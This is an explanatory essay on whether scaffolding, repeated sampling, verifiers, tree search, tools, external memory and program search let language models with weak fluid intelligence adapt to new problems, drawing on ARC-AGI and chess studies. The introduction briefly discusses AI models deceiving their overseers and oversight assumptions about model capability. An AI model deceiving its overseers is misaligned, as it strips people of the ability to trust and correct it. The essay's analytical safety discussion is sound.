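# Whether scaffolding, search and tool use make adaptable systems out of models that lack fluid intelligence

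## What do fluid and crystallized intelligence mean for an AI system?

Crystallized intelligence is the ability to use knowledge and skills already learned, such as reciting a multiplication table or playing a well-known chess opening. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems that learned skills don't cover, with little experience of them. Psychologists drew this distinction for people in the 1940s. AI researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn a great deal from text but are much less reliable on problems unlike anything in that text.

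Some writers on AI safety find the patchiness reassuring. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, calls weak fluid intelligence "great news for alignment risk" for as long as it lasts, because a model that reasons poorly in new situations would have trouble deceiving its overseers. But people seldom run a model on its own. They wrap it in code that lets it search, run programs, take notes and try again. If the whole system can adapt where the model alone can't, the model's weak fluid intelligence may no longer be reassuring.

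### Where the distinction comes from

The psychologist Raymond Cattell, who wanted an intelligence test free of cultural bias, published the terms "fluid" and "crystallized" ability in 1943. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reprints his definition of fluid ability as a general capacity to perceive relations between any items, new or old. This capacity grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits "long established in a particular field". Fluid ability built those habits, but using them no longer requires insight.

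Letters in the archives persuaded Brown that Cattell had taken much of the idea from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had described two types of intelligence, A and B, which Cattell renamed. Hebb had been testing patients after brain surgery, with puzzling results. One 27-year-old man's score on a standard IQ test rose from 83 to 94 after he lost tissue from both frontal lobes. Hebb and the surgeon Wilder Penfield thought the tests had failed to detect the damage, and that it might show up in planning, in initiative, or in adapting to a drastic change of surroundings.

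That worry applies to machines almost unchanged. Cattell held that every intelligence test measures the combined result of both abilities, so a score doesn't show which of them produced it. This matters less for people, because a skilled adult must at some point have had the fluid ability to acquire the skill. A language model gets its skills from text that people wrote, so those skills are much weaker evidence of fluid ability. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* describes its author's earlier expectation that human-level results on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, would mean that general AI had arrived. Models then did very well on the SAT while remaining mediocre at many other things.

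### The model and the code around it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the network's weights, which are billions of numbers that stay fixed afterwards in ordinary use. Any information specific to the current task has to fit into the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can process at once. The window empties when a session ends, so the model itself keeps nothing from the session. Many recent models, called reasoning models, generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

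The scaffold is the code around the model. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, calls the term fuzzy but gives a workable definition of a scaffold as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine, normally without changing the model's internals. The scaffold feeds the model information, stores its notes, controls when it is called again and runs its tool calls. A tool call is model output in an agreed format that the scaffold treats as a command, for instance to run a program or search the web. The scaffold carries out the command and pastes the result into the context window. Some scaffolds include a verifier, a procedure that checks a proposed answer. The component model is the trained model inside the scaffold, with its weights held fixed. The assembled system is the model, scaffold and tools together.

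Suppose the task is to choose a chess move. The scaffold sends the position to the model, which outputs a knight move. A program that encodes the rules of chess reports that the move is illegal because it would expose the king to check. The scaffold adds that report to the context window and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a rook move, the program accepts it, and the loop stops.

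The model with a legality checker will make fewer illegal moves than the model alone, even though no weights have changed. But the checker can't tell good legal moves from bad ones. The designer would have to add a chess engine for that, and the engine would then be choosing the moves instead of the model.

### Efficiency or computation?

The AI researcher François Chollet has done the most to bring the idea of fluid intelligence into the field. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* proposes measuring a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires skills. The measure accounts for the range of tasks, how much they differ from what the system is prepared for, the knowledge it starts with (its priors) and the experience it gets. If two systems reach the same level at the same unfamiliar tasks, the one that started with less knowledge and practised less is more intelligent.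 A program that becomes a chess master after millions of practice games is highly skilled, but under this definition its skill alone is a poor indication of how intelligent it is.

Chollet built a test to match, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor released in 2025, keeps the same format, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARC-AGI-2*. Each task is a small set of grids, up to 30 cells by 30, with ten possible colours. The solver sees typically two to five demonstration pairs, in which an unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The solver then has to construct the output for a new input grid, and gets two attempts for each test input.

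In an easy task, the rule might be that objects fall to the bottom. One ARC-AGI-2 task requires the solver to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into its matching hole. The puzzles require counting, symmetry and the notion of an object, but no language or facts about the world. Each task has its own rule, so in principle nobody can prepare for it.

People manage these puzzles without training. At least two members of the public solved every task in ARC-AGI-2, and testers got about two-thirds of the test grids they attempted right. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, publishes some tasks as a public set that developers can study. Official scores for commercial models come from a semi-private set, which the foundation does not publish but which companies' servers have processed during testing. A separate private set serves the final round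 of its competitions. (ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, swaps the grids for interactive games.)

Another definition, which dates from 2025, goes by computation. Crystallized intelligence is then whatever a system achieves with very little of it, such as a single pass through a neural network. Fluid intelligence is the improvement over that baseline when the system uses all the computation it has:

fluid intelligence = performance with full computation − performance with minimal computation

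In a modern chess engine, a neural network evaluates the position instantly, and a search through possible continuations then improves on that evaluation. The quality of the instant evaluation is the engine's crystallized intelligence, and the improvement from search is its fluid intelligence. This definition is convenient for studying scaffolds because a loop that calls a model fifty times is partly a way of using more computation.

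Brute-force search poses a problem for the 2025 definition. A program could combine simple grid operations (rotate, recolour, crop) in millions of ways and keep any combination that turns every demonstration input into its output. It would solve almost nothing with a second of computing but might solve a good deal with a day, so nearly all of its ability would count as fluid under that definition.

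The best entry in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden tasks. Chollet and colleagues found that all the entries together had solved 49%, mostly by variations on brute-force program search, and they treat this as a defect in the test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the foundation's page on the second version, acknowledges that exhaustive search could eventually solve ARC-AGI given unlimited resources, but says this "would not represent true intelligence". For the new version, the foundation removed every evaluation task that a 2020 entry had solved. The winning 2020 program scores 17% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on that of ARC-AGI-2.

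The same search is therefore almost purely fluid on one definition and hardly intelligent on Chollet's. The reason it fails on Chollet's is less obvious, because the search needs only the handful of demonstration pairs, which is no more experience of the task than a person gets. The 2019 definition counts priors and experience against a system, but not computation. The case against brute force therefore has to rest either on the knowledge that programmers supplied when they picked the grid operations, or on the cost of computing, which ARC Prize began to report alongside scores only with the benchmark's second version. In late 2024, for example, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000.

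This ambiguity also applies to an assembled system, whose weights hold vast priors, whose designers add more, and whose loops use a lot of computation. Under the 2025 definition, a scaffold has fluid intelligence if more calls to the model raise its score. Someone who follows Chollet would first want to know how much computation the calls used and how much of the solution the designers had already supplied. Part of the disagreement over scaffolds is therefore about what "fluid intelligence" means, and experiments can't settle that part.

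### Measuring the distance from what a model has seen

Both definitions are also hard to apply in practice, because a puzzle tests fluid intelligence only if it is new to the system, and few outsiders know what a commercial model's training data contained. ARC was supposed to avoid this problem by using hidden tasks, but *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), written by the benchmark's makers, reports that this protection has weakened. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as bare numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the ARC colour scheme. The makers infer that ARC data figured heavily in its training, though they can't say how much this raised its scores. They think reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, enough to handle tasks somewhat different from what the models know,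 but that it still depends on how well training covered the general area.

Chess makes it possible to measure how far a problem is from a model's training data. Millions of recorded games show which positions are common, and a few random moves are enough to reach positions that probably nobody has recorded. *Trapped in the Past?* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses this to separate recall from reasoning. It defines crystallized intelligence as accuracy on positions like those in the training data and fluid intelligence as accuracy on positions unlike them. The "generalization gap" is the average error on unfamiliar positions minus the average error on familiar ones. A small gap indicates strong fluid intelligence, provided the model plays the familiar positions well.

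They assembled three sets of 500 chess positions. The familiar positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between masters. For the intermediate set, they played ten random legal moves from the starting position and discarded any result that appeared in the database. These boards still look roughly like normal chess. For the least familiar set, they placed ten pieces per side at random, requiring only that the position be valid.

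Three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5) then had to name the strongest move in each position. Each got one prompt and gave one answer, with no scaffold. The chess engine Stockfish scored the moves in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. A move that loses fewer than 10 centipawns is as good as the engine's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the same as being checkmated.

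Without extended reasoning, the average loss over all positions fell from 808 centipawns for GPT-3.5 to 540 for GPT-4o and 464 for GPT-5. Much of that loss came from illegal moves. GPT-3.5 produced a legal move in only 25% of positions and GPT-5 in 66%, and across the models illegal moves were nearly five times as common on the random boards as on the familiar ones. When Pleiss and colleagues excluded illegal moves, GPT-5 lost 26 centipawns per move in familiar positions, about a quarter of the loss from picking legal moves at random, but on the random boards it did no better than random picking.

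Pleiss and colleagues then let GPT-5 reason at moderate length. Its loss fell to 12 centipawns in familiar positions, the level of an advanced player, but stayed at 299 in random ones, even though it used about 17,000 tokens per random position, compared with 11,800 per intermediate position and 3,400 per familiar one. They conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies crystallized knowledge and does little to help the model discover anything new.

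Their figures support a weaker claim. Reasoning cut the average loss by a factor of about 4.4 in familiar positions, 6.8 in the intermediate set, where no position occurs in the masters' database, and 2.9 on the random boards. If reasoning only helped the model find the right memory, it should not help most in the intermediate set. The average loss of 299 is also misleading on its own, because the standard deviation is 428, which suggests many sound moves and a minority of disastrous ones.

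A board with twenty randomly placed pieces is unfamiliar, but it may also be harder to play, and comparison with random moves only partly corrects for this. No human players took the same test, so we don't know how much of the drop is specific to language models. GPT-5 is also several model generations old, dating from August 2025.

The evidence is still convincing that these models played worse as the positions got stranger, to the point of breaking the rules. But this finding is about the models on their own. Their most common gross error was the illegal move, which a rule checker in a loop would catch, and the study doesn't show how well the models would have played with one.

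### Judging the whole system

Given how far the definitions diverge, it makes more sense to judge an assembled system by what it can do than to ask whether it "has" fluid intelligence. Adaptability in this functional sense has three marks:

- The system solves tasks that neither its component model nor its designers have seen.
- It needs little experience of a task to do so, meaning few examples, few trial actions and few failures.
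- It keeps what it learned, so that the next problem of the same kind comes easier.

The list deliberately omits computation. The cost of a solution may be essential to a theory of intelligence, but for safety it matters mainly because it limits how often a system can adapt. If an overseer relies on a model being unable to handle a new situation, that assumption is still wrong if the model can handle it for $20,000 each time.

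Brute-force search does fairly well on the first two marks, at least on ARC-AGI-1, as long as the operations its designers choose don't build in too much of the solution. It fails the third completely, because even after trying a million candidate programs, it starts the next puzzle from scratch. The chess loop has the same defect, because the message about the exposed king is lost when the context window ends. One commenter on *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* pointed out that fluid intelligence matters far more to a system that can't remember its solutions to new problems. Learning during deployment would therefore make up for some of the weakness in fluid intelligence, though the commenter thought it would improve efficiency more than total capability.

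## How can a loop of code make a fixed model adapt to a new problem?

A scaffold can improve on a fixed model's first answer in several ways. Some only draw out ability the model already has, while others supply information or exact computation that it lacks.

### Trying many times

The simplest loop runs the model repeatedly on the same problem. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it normally uses these probabilities to pick one at random, so two runs from the same prompt can produce different answers. Many runs may therefore turn up an idea that any single run would probably miss.

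Suppose each try has a probability p of being right, and each starts afresh from the same prompt, so that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p. Two tries both fail with probability (1 − p)(1 − p), and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one right answer is the remainder:

P(at least one right answer in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the probability p that a single try is right is 0.001, one try will almost always fail, but 1,000 tries have a 63% chance of including a right answer and 5,000 have a 99% chance. If p is zero, more tries don't help. Models seldom give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but p can be too small for any practical number of tries. If p is one in a billion, 5,000 tries have a 0.0005% chance of including a right answer.

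In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 tries per problem and measured "coverage", the share of problems with at least one right answer among the tries. On programming contest problems, the coverage of Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02% with one try to 7.1% with 10,000. The older Pythia models stayed at zero on the same problems even after 10,000 tries, perhaps because they were trained on less code.

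Their best-known result comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source software projects. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of them with one try and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time resolved 43% with one try. Five tries with this model resolved more issues than one try with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price. These models are long out of date, but several tries with a cheaper model can still beat one try with a more expensive one. Reaching 56% requires tests that recognise a correct fix, and these often don't exist yet for a new bug.

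A model's average success rate on a benchmark is a poor guide to how fast its coverage will grow with more tries. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If it had a 27% chance of solving each problem on every try, ten tries would give 96% coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports an actual figure of 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

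Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the general pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On any single problem, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula requires. But the average success rate across problems improves much more slowly, along a power law, because a small group of very hard problems holds it down. Extra tries therefore help soonest on problems that the model could nearly do anyway. Problems for which it has no learned skill are more likely to be in this very hard group.

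### Recognising a right answer

Five thousand answers that probably include a right one are of little use until a verifier picks it out. Suppose again that p = 0.001, and that the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 tries, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong, so the verifier accepts 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones. Only 100 of the 1,099 accepted answers, or about 9%, are right.

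In general, if the verifier accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones,

P(right, given accepted) = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula, so more tries can't raise the 9%. Iyengar proves that when a system submits a random accepted answer, its chance of being right is this precision multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts anything. After 1,000 tries in the example, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer is right, but a 9% chance that the system submits a right one.

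For half of the accepted answers to be right, the verifier could accept only about one in a thousand wrong answers. The worse the model is at a problem, the stricter the check has to be. This makes it harder for a scaffold to make up for weak fluid intelligence, because the model is likely to have a small chance of producing a right answer on unfamiliar problems.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), a reply to *Large Language Monkeys*, emphasized this ceiling. Stroebl and colleagues took programs that had passed the ordinary tests of HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, and ran them against a much larger set of tests. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs failed. For some models, the accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o,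 so no number of tries could have matched GPT-4o's accuracy.

More tries could even do harm. Stroebl and colleagues added 1 point for a right submission, subtracted 4 for a wrong one, and ignored the cost of computing. With this scoring, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they compared. Models solve the easy tasks within a few tries, so a program that passes only after many tries is probably for a hard task, where false passes are more common.

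Iyengar's later analysis is compatible with this, although it found that wrong programs from stronger models pass the ordinary tests more often. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that pass rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, but fewer of them. At those rates, if the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 5%, and all right programs pass, then about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, against 22% of the weak model's. Together, the findings mean that developers have to measure a verifier again whenever they change the model.

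Many problems have no tests. Brown and colleagues tried two common substitutes on MATH: a majority vote among the answers, and a reward model, a second network trained to score them. Between 100 and 10,000 tries, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best selection method's success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote misses a right answer that turns up once in a thousand tries, because some wrong answer will be more common. Making right answers more likely doesn't always help either. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, a 2026 paper, describes a sampling method that does this but favours the most common wrong answer even more.

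Another substitute is to have language models judge the answers, but the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Nine judgements per answer worked no better than one on those problems, but raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on a set of hard science questions. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that judging gets more accurate with a finer scoring scale, repeated evaluations and separate criteria.

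The gap between how often a model generates a right answer and how often the system selects one has narrowed but not closed. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a single attempt was right on 52% of easy and medium problems, while 16 attempts included a right answer for 90% of them. On two harder sets, a selection method closed only 29% and 13% of the gap between majority voting and picking a right answer whenever one was generated.

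### Changing the odds between tries

However often plain sampling fails, the next try starts from the same prompt with the same p. Revision from feedback changes the prompt. The scaffold adds the failed answer and a report of what was wrong with it, so each try has its own probability, given the failures before it:

P(at least one right answer) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

A combination lock with three dials shows how much feedback can matter. Someone who guesses at random, remembers nothing and learns only that each guess failed has a probability of p = 0.001 of opening the lock on each try, and a 63% chance of opening it within 1,000 tries. If the lock also shows which dials are correct, the guesser can leave those alone, move each of the others on by one digit after every failed try, and open the lock within ten tries.

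Feedback from a computer program can work the same way. "Wrong answer" rules out one candidate, whereas "line 12 divides by zero when the list is empty" rules out a whole class of them. But p rises only if the model can use the report, and a misleading report can lower p.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models can't reliably plan or check plans by themselves, but are good at suggesting candidates. In their "LLM-Modulo" design, the model proposes a plan and external critics examine it. The critics may report only that the plan failed, list one or all of its errors, or suggest a repair. The scaffold passes the criticism back to the model, and the loop ends when every critic that checks correctness accepts the plan.

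Any plan the critics accept is correct, at least by the rules they encode. But the critics can only accept or reject what the model proposes, so the loop finds a correct plan only if the model proposes one.

The loop's success depends on both the model and the checker. GPT-4 alone solved about 35% of problems in Blocks World, a classic test in which the planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks. With error reports from VAL, a program that checks plans against formal rules, success rose to 82% within 15 rounds. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite a version that gives the actions and objects misleading names but leaves the logic alone. A conventional planning program does just as well on this version as on the original. VAL was also as reliable as before, but the loop reached only about 10% because the model seldom suggested a plausible plan.

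It is less clear how much the error reports contributed to the 82%. If every problem had a 35% chance of being solved on each try, fifteen independent tries with the same checker would have solved over 99% of them. The problems surely vary in difficulty, so the actual figure for independent tries would be lower. Still, a fair test of feedback has to compare it with an equal number of plain retries.

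The same group found that feedback without a reliable checker could be worse than no feedback. They had GPT-4 solve graph-colouring puzzles, in which no two connected points may share a colour, and then criticise its own solutions. It did worse than when it answered only once, because it rejected correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

These tests used models from 2023 and 2024 that were not reasoning models, so they are weak evidence that current models can't plan or find their own mistakes. The argument about guarantees applies better to current models, because even a very good guess isn't guaranteed to be right until something reliable checks it. But someone has to supply the checker's rules. In LLM-Modulo, human experts supply them once for each domain, and a model helps draft them.

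### Searching through partial answers

Sampling and revision both work on complete answers, while tree search checks partial answers and drops bad ones early. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt then succeeds about once in 1,024 tries. If a checker can judge each step before the next one begins, the system needs two tries per step on average, or about 20 single-step attempts in all.

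Google DeepMind's 2017 Go program AlphaGo Zero shows unusually clearly how much tree search adds. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes the program. The program's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Used alone, the network plays the move with the highest probability.

The search uses the same network many times before each move. Every simulation follows a path of moves from the current position, favouring moves that have scored well and moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages that value into the score of each move on the path. The program then favours the move that the simulations visited most. During training, it ran 1,600 simulations per move in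 about 0.4 seconds.

In the final tournament, with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The raw network, which used the same weights without search, reached 3,055, so the whole difference came from search. A player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. At a gap of 2,130 points, the raw network would win roughly one game in 200,000.

This result shows that a fixed network can play Go far better with search than by relying on its first answer, provided the search can look ahead accurately. It doesn't measure adaptability, because the network had already trained on 29 million games of Go, and the search could use the rules to work out the exact position after any sequence of moves. A system facing an unfamiliar problem would have neither advantage.

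Tree search with language models often depends on more help from designers. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the "tree" in Tree of Thoughts, a method that has a model propose and assess partial solutions, is mostly a way to generate varied prompts, which designers have to set up for each type of problem. One of the method's main demonstration tasks is to combine four numbers to make 24, where simple arithmetic can check every answer.

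### Adding information and exact computation

Retrieval means looking something up, in a document collection or on the web, and pasting it into the context window. Without it, one pass through the model can draw only on its weights and the original prompt. If a user asks for the nine-digit serial number of a machine built after training ended, the model has about a one in a billion chance of guessing it, and thousands of extra tries would almost certainly fail too. Once the scaffold has retrieved the machine's record, the model only has to copy the number, so p rises from almost zero to nearly 1.

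Retrieval can only supply information that somebody has already written down, so it mainly extends the system's crystallized intelligence. It can still help with a new problem if the model lacks ordinary knowledge, such as the contents of a manual for a programming language it has never seen. The model then has to apply the manual to a case that the manual doesn't mention.

Tools such as calculators and program interpreters can also do calculations that a model does unreliably. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, and it can make a mistake in any step of a long calculation. A program that multiplies two 30-digit numbers gets the right result every time. If the model can write a program for a problem, it no longer has to carry out the steps itself, but the answer will still be wrong if the program solves the wrong problem.

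Exact tools also improve verification. *T1* (2025) proposes a filter for small language models that uses tools to discard wrong solutions before a verifier chooses among the rest. It proves, in a simplified setting, that the final choice is more likely to be right when the verifier accepts fewer wrong answers. In the example with p = 0.001, a filter that cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 1% to 0.01% would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 9% to 91%.

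### Storing state outside the weights

A model with a limited context window that always picks the most likely next token can receive only a finite number of different inputs, which makes it a finite automaton in the theory of computation. Finite automata can't do everything a computer can. For example, they can't check whether the brackets balance in strings of arbitrary length, because the number of open brackets to keep track of has no upper limit.

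In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) proved that an external memory removes this limit. The scaffold in the proof stores named pieces of text, one of which is the next prompt. In each cycle, it fetches that prompt, fills in stored values, calls the model, and writes the values from the model's output to memory. The scaffold does only simple pattern matching, so that the computing power can't be attributed to it.

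Schuurmans wrote prompts that make this system imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. The machine in the proof has 15 internal states and two symbols. Each step follows a rule of the form "in this state, on reading a 1, write a 0, move left and switch to that state". Only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans ran each through Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B model, and the output was correct every time. Any computation is a sequence of such steps, so the model with its memory can compute anything that is computable.

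Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) gave a second proof, without the separate memory, in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Their loop appends the model's output to a growing sequence and moves the context window along it, so the sequence itself serves as memory. They checked that one fixed prompt led Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply all 2,027 necessary rules correctly.

In the first of these proofs, the model does the job of a table with 29 entries, which a tiny conventional program could do with far less computation. Somebody must also write the program that the machine runs. The proof shows that a program exists for every solvable puzzle, but not whether the system could find it from three examples.

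A universal machine can also be very slow. Woods and Neary report in *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines* that for forty years the best known simulations by some of the smallest universal machines were exponentially slow. They proved a better bound, which grows with roughly the eighth power of the original running time. Under that bound, simulating a computation of 1,000 steps could still take on the order of 10^24 steps, before a further logarithmic factor. Their machines differ from the one Schuurmans used.

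In practice, external state such as notes lets a system work on a task too large for its context window, keep intermediate results, and avoid repeating a failed approach. In terms of the formulas, a record of failures allows a later try to have a higher p than the first.

### Turning search into skill

All these mechanisms leave the weights unchanged, and the system has to run them again on every problem. Developers can also use amortised search, which means training a model once on the results of search so that it later produces similar answers directly.

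AlphaGo Zero depended on training its network on the results of its own search. After each round of games against itself, training adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to those the search had produced, and its predictions of the winner came closer to the actual results. The improved network then made the next search stronger. By the end, the network without search had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the earlier version that had used search to beat the European champion. Chess engines have used a similar method. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), the network in Stockfish 16 learned from position values that an earlier version of Stockfish had computed.

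The equivalent for language models is to sample many solutions, keep those that a verifier accepts, and train on them. Stroebl and colleagues note that developers of many reasoning models do this, and that wrong solutions the verifier accepts enter the training data too. If one solution in 1,000 is correct and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example, about ten of every eleven solutions kept would be wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommend training on plans that sound critics have approved.

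Amortisation, or training a model on the results of its own searches, lets the model learn some of what it previously had to search for. The 2025 definition counts only the gain from extra computation as fluid, so the trained model can score as less fluid on those tasks only because its first answers have improved. A type of puzzle that takes thousands of tries this year may take one try with next year's model, even if that model is no better at types of puzzle on which nobody has run a search yet.

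## Can program search solve puzzles that the model alone cannot?

Program search means generating many candidate programs and keeping those that reproduce the given examples. It suits the ARC puzzles because each puzzle includes demonstrations to check candidates against, and a program that captures the rule must turn every demonstration input into its output. Search has repeatedly raised models' scores on these puzzles far above their unaided scores, in one case from 5% to 43%. Researchers still disagree about whether this counts as adapting to something new.

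The early scores are out of date as measures of what AI can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The early results are still useful evidence about loops, because they often include scores for the same model with and without one.

### One puzzle, step by step

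One puzzle in the public set, 0934a4d8, consists of grids filled with an intricate, nearly symmetrical pattern. A light blue rectangle covers part of each pattern, and the solver has to output the part underneath.

Suppose a scaffold shows this puzzle to a model and asks for a Python program that solves it. The model's first program finds the rectangle, takes the cells at the mirror-image position on the other side of the grid, and flips them. The scaffold runs this program on the demonstration inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs. Most of the cells are wrong because the pattern's axis of symmetry is one cell to the right of the grid's centre, so the program copied cells from two columns away from the right place. The scaffold returns the program to the model with a list of the mismatches. A revised program moves the axis and reproduces every demonstration.

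The scaffold now runs the revised program on the test grid, and the program fails because the rectangle is so far to the left that part of its mirror image would lie outside the grid. People discussing the puzzle under Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), a post about a program-search system, ran into the same problem, and one of them thought the puzzle was faulty. Another found a rule that works, which uses top-to-bottom symmetry to fill in the lower half of the hidden part and rotates a different piece of the pattern to fill in the rest. This rule and the program's rule both fit the demonstrations, so checking programs against the demonstrations can't distinguish them.

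Checking a program against a handful of demonstrations is therefore a good test but not a perfect one. Many systems run all the programs that pass and submit the most common output grids.

### From brute force to language models

The brute-force program that won the 2020 contest with 20% used no language model. This method is limited by how quickly the number of possible combinations of grid operations grows with program length. A library of 100 operations yields 10,000 two-step programs but 100 million four-step ones. Even so, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best single brute-force entry had reached 40% by 2024. Neural networks did far worse at first. No deep-learning entry in 2020 scored above 1%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of the public evaluation tasks when prompted with them directly.

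A language model can write programs in an ordinary language such as Python, and most of its guesses are at least loosely related to the puzzle. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research showed how much this helps, using a scaffold around GPT-4o. The scaffold gave the model each puzzle as images and text, with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and collected about 5,000 programs per puzzle. It then picked the 12 programs whose outputs were closest to correct and had GPT-4o attempt about 3,000 repairs, showing it how the actual output differed from the expected output each time. The scaffold chose the final answer by a vote among the outputs of the programs that solved every demonstration.

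This system solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks, with three guesses per task. On the semi-private set, a version that generated fewer programs scored 43%, while GPT-4o alone scored 5%.

Most of the programs were fresh attempts, but repairing programs raised the score more than writing the same number of fresh ones would have. The 3,000 repairs raised it from 37% to 50%. Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of fresh programs added about three percentage points. At that rate, 3,000 more fresh programs would have added only two or three points, and reaching 50% without repairs would have taken about 100,000 programs per task.

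Some of the remaining failures had little to do with reasoning. GPT-4o couldn't reliably read the colours of cells from an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12, and it often made small errors such as being off by one row. Sampling more programs was not a realistic way to overcome these weaknesses, since Chollet and colleagues estimated that a system like Greenblatt's would need to generate, test and debug about 100 million programs per task to score 85%.

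*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024), by the startup founder Jeremy Berman, describes an "evolutionary" search centered on repeated revision. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a batch of Python functions, and the scaffold ranks them by how many demonstrations each gets entirely right, then by how many individual cells it gets right. The scaffold shows the best functions and their errors to the model, which writes the next generation.

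If thirty functions solve the first two demonstrations and one function solves only the third, keeping only the top scorers can discard the one function that handles the third. Berman therefore had some prompts combine several parent functions that together solved as many demonstrations as possible. With up to 500 functions per task, the system scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, while ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives 14% for Claude alone.

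Berman also compared revision with an equal number of plain retries on 60 training tasks, using 200 calls per task. Revision over four generations of 50 functions solved 45 tasks, and plain retries in one generation of 200 solved 42. A difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance.

### Harder puzzles and stronger models

The rules in ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several steps. Two of the first systems to do well on the benchmark used Grok-4, a reasoning model from xAI that scored 16.0% on its own.

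The scaffold in Eric Pang's write-up for the code repository *arc_agi* (2025) keeps a library of programs so that it doesn't start every puzzle from scratch. For each new puzzle, it runs the whole library on the demonstrations and puts two programs that score well into the prompt as starting points. It then adds the best new program to the library. A first pass through 1,000 public training tasks left 538 programs in the library, and the system then scored 26.0% on the semi-private set with only ten calls per puzzle. It's unclear how much the library contributed, because ten calls with feedback would probably beat a single call even without the library, and Pang published no score for the same system with an empty library.

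In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman (2025) describes switching from Python programs to English instructions because the rules in ARC-AGI-2 were often too complicated to express neatly in Python. Grok-4 writes up to 40 sets of instructions per puzzle. Separate calls to the model follow each set on the demonstration inputs, and the scaffold scores the resulting grids. This raised the score on the semi-private set to 29.4%.

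The switch made the check less reliable, because a Python interpreter executes a program exactly, whereas a model may apply correct instructions wrongly. Berman saw Grok-4 describe clearly asymmetrical objects as symmetrical. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, also says the method is impossible with models weaker than Grok-4.

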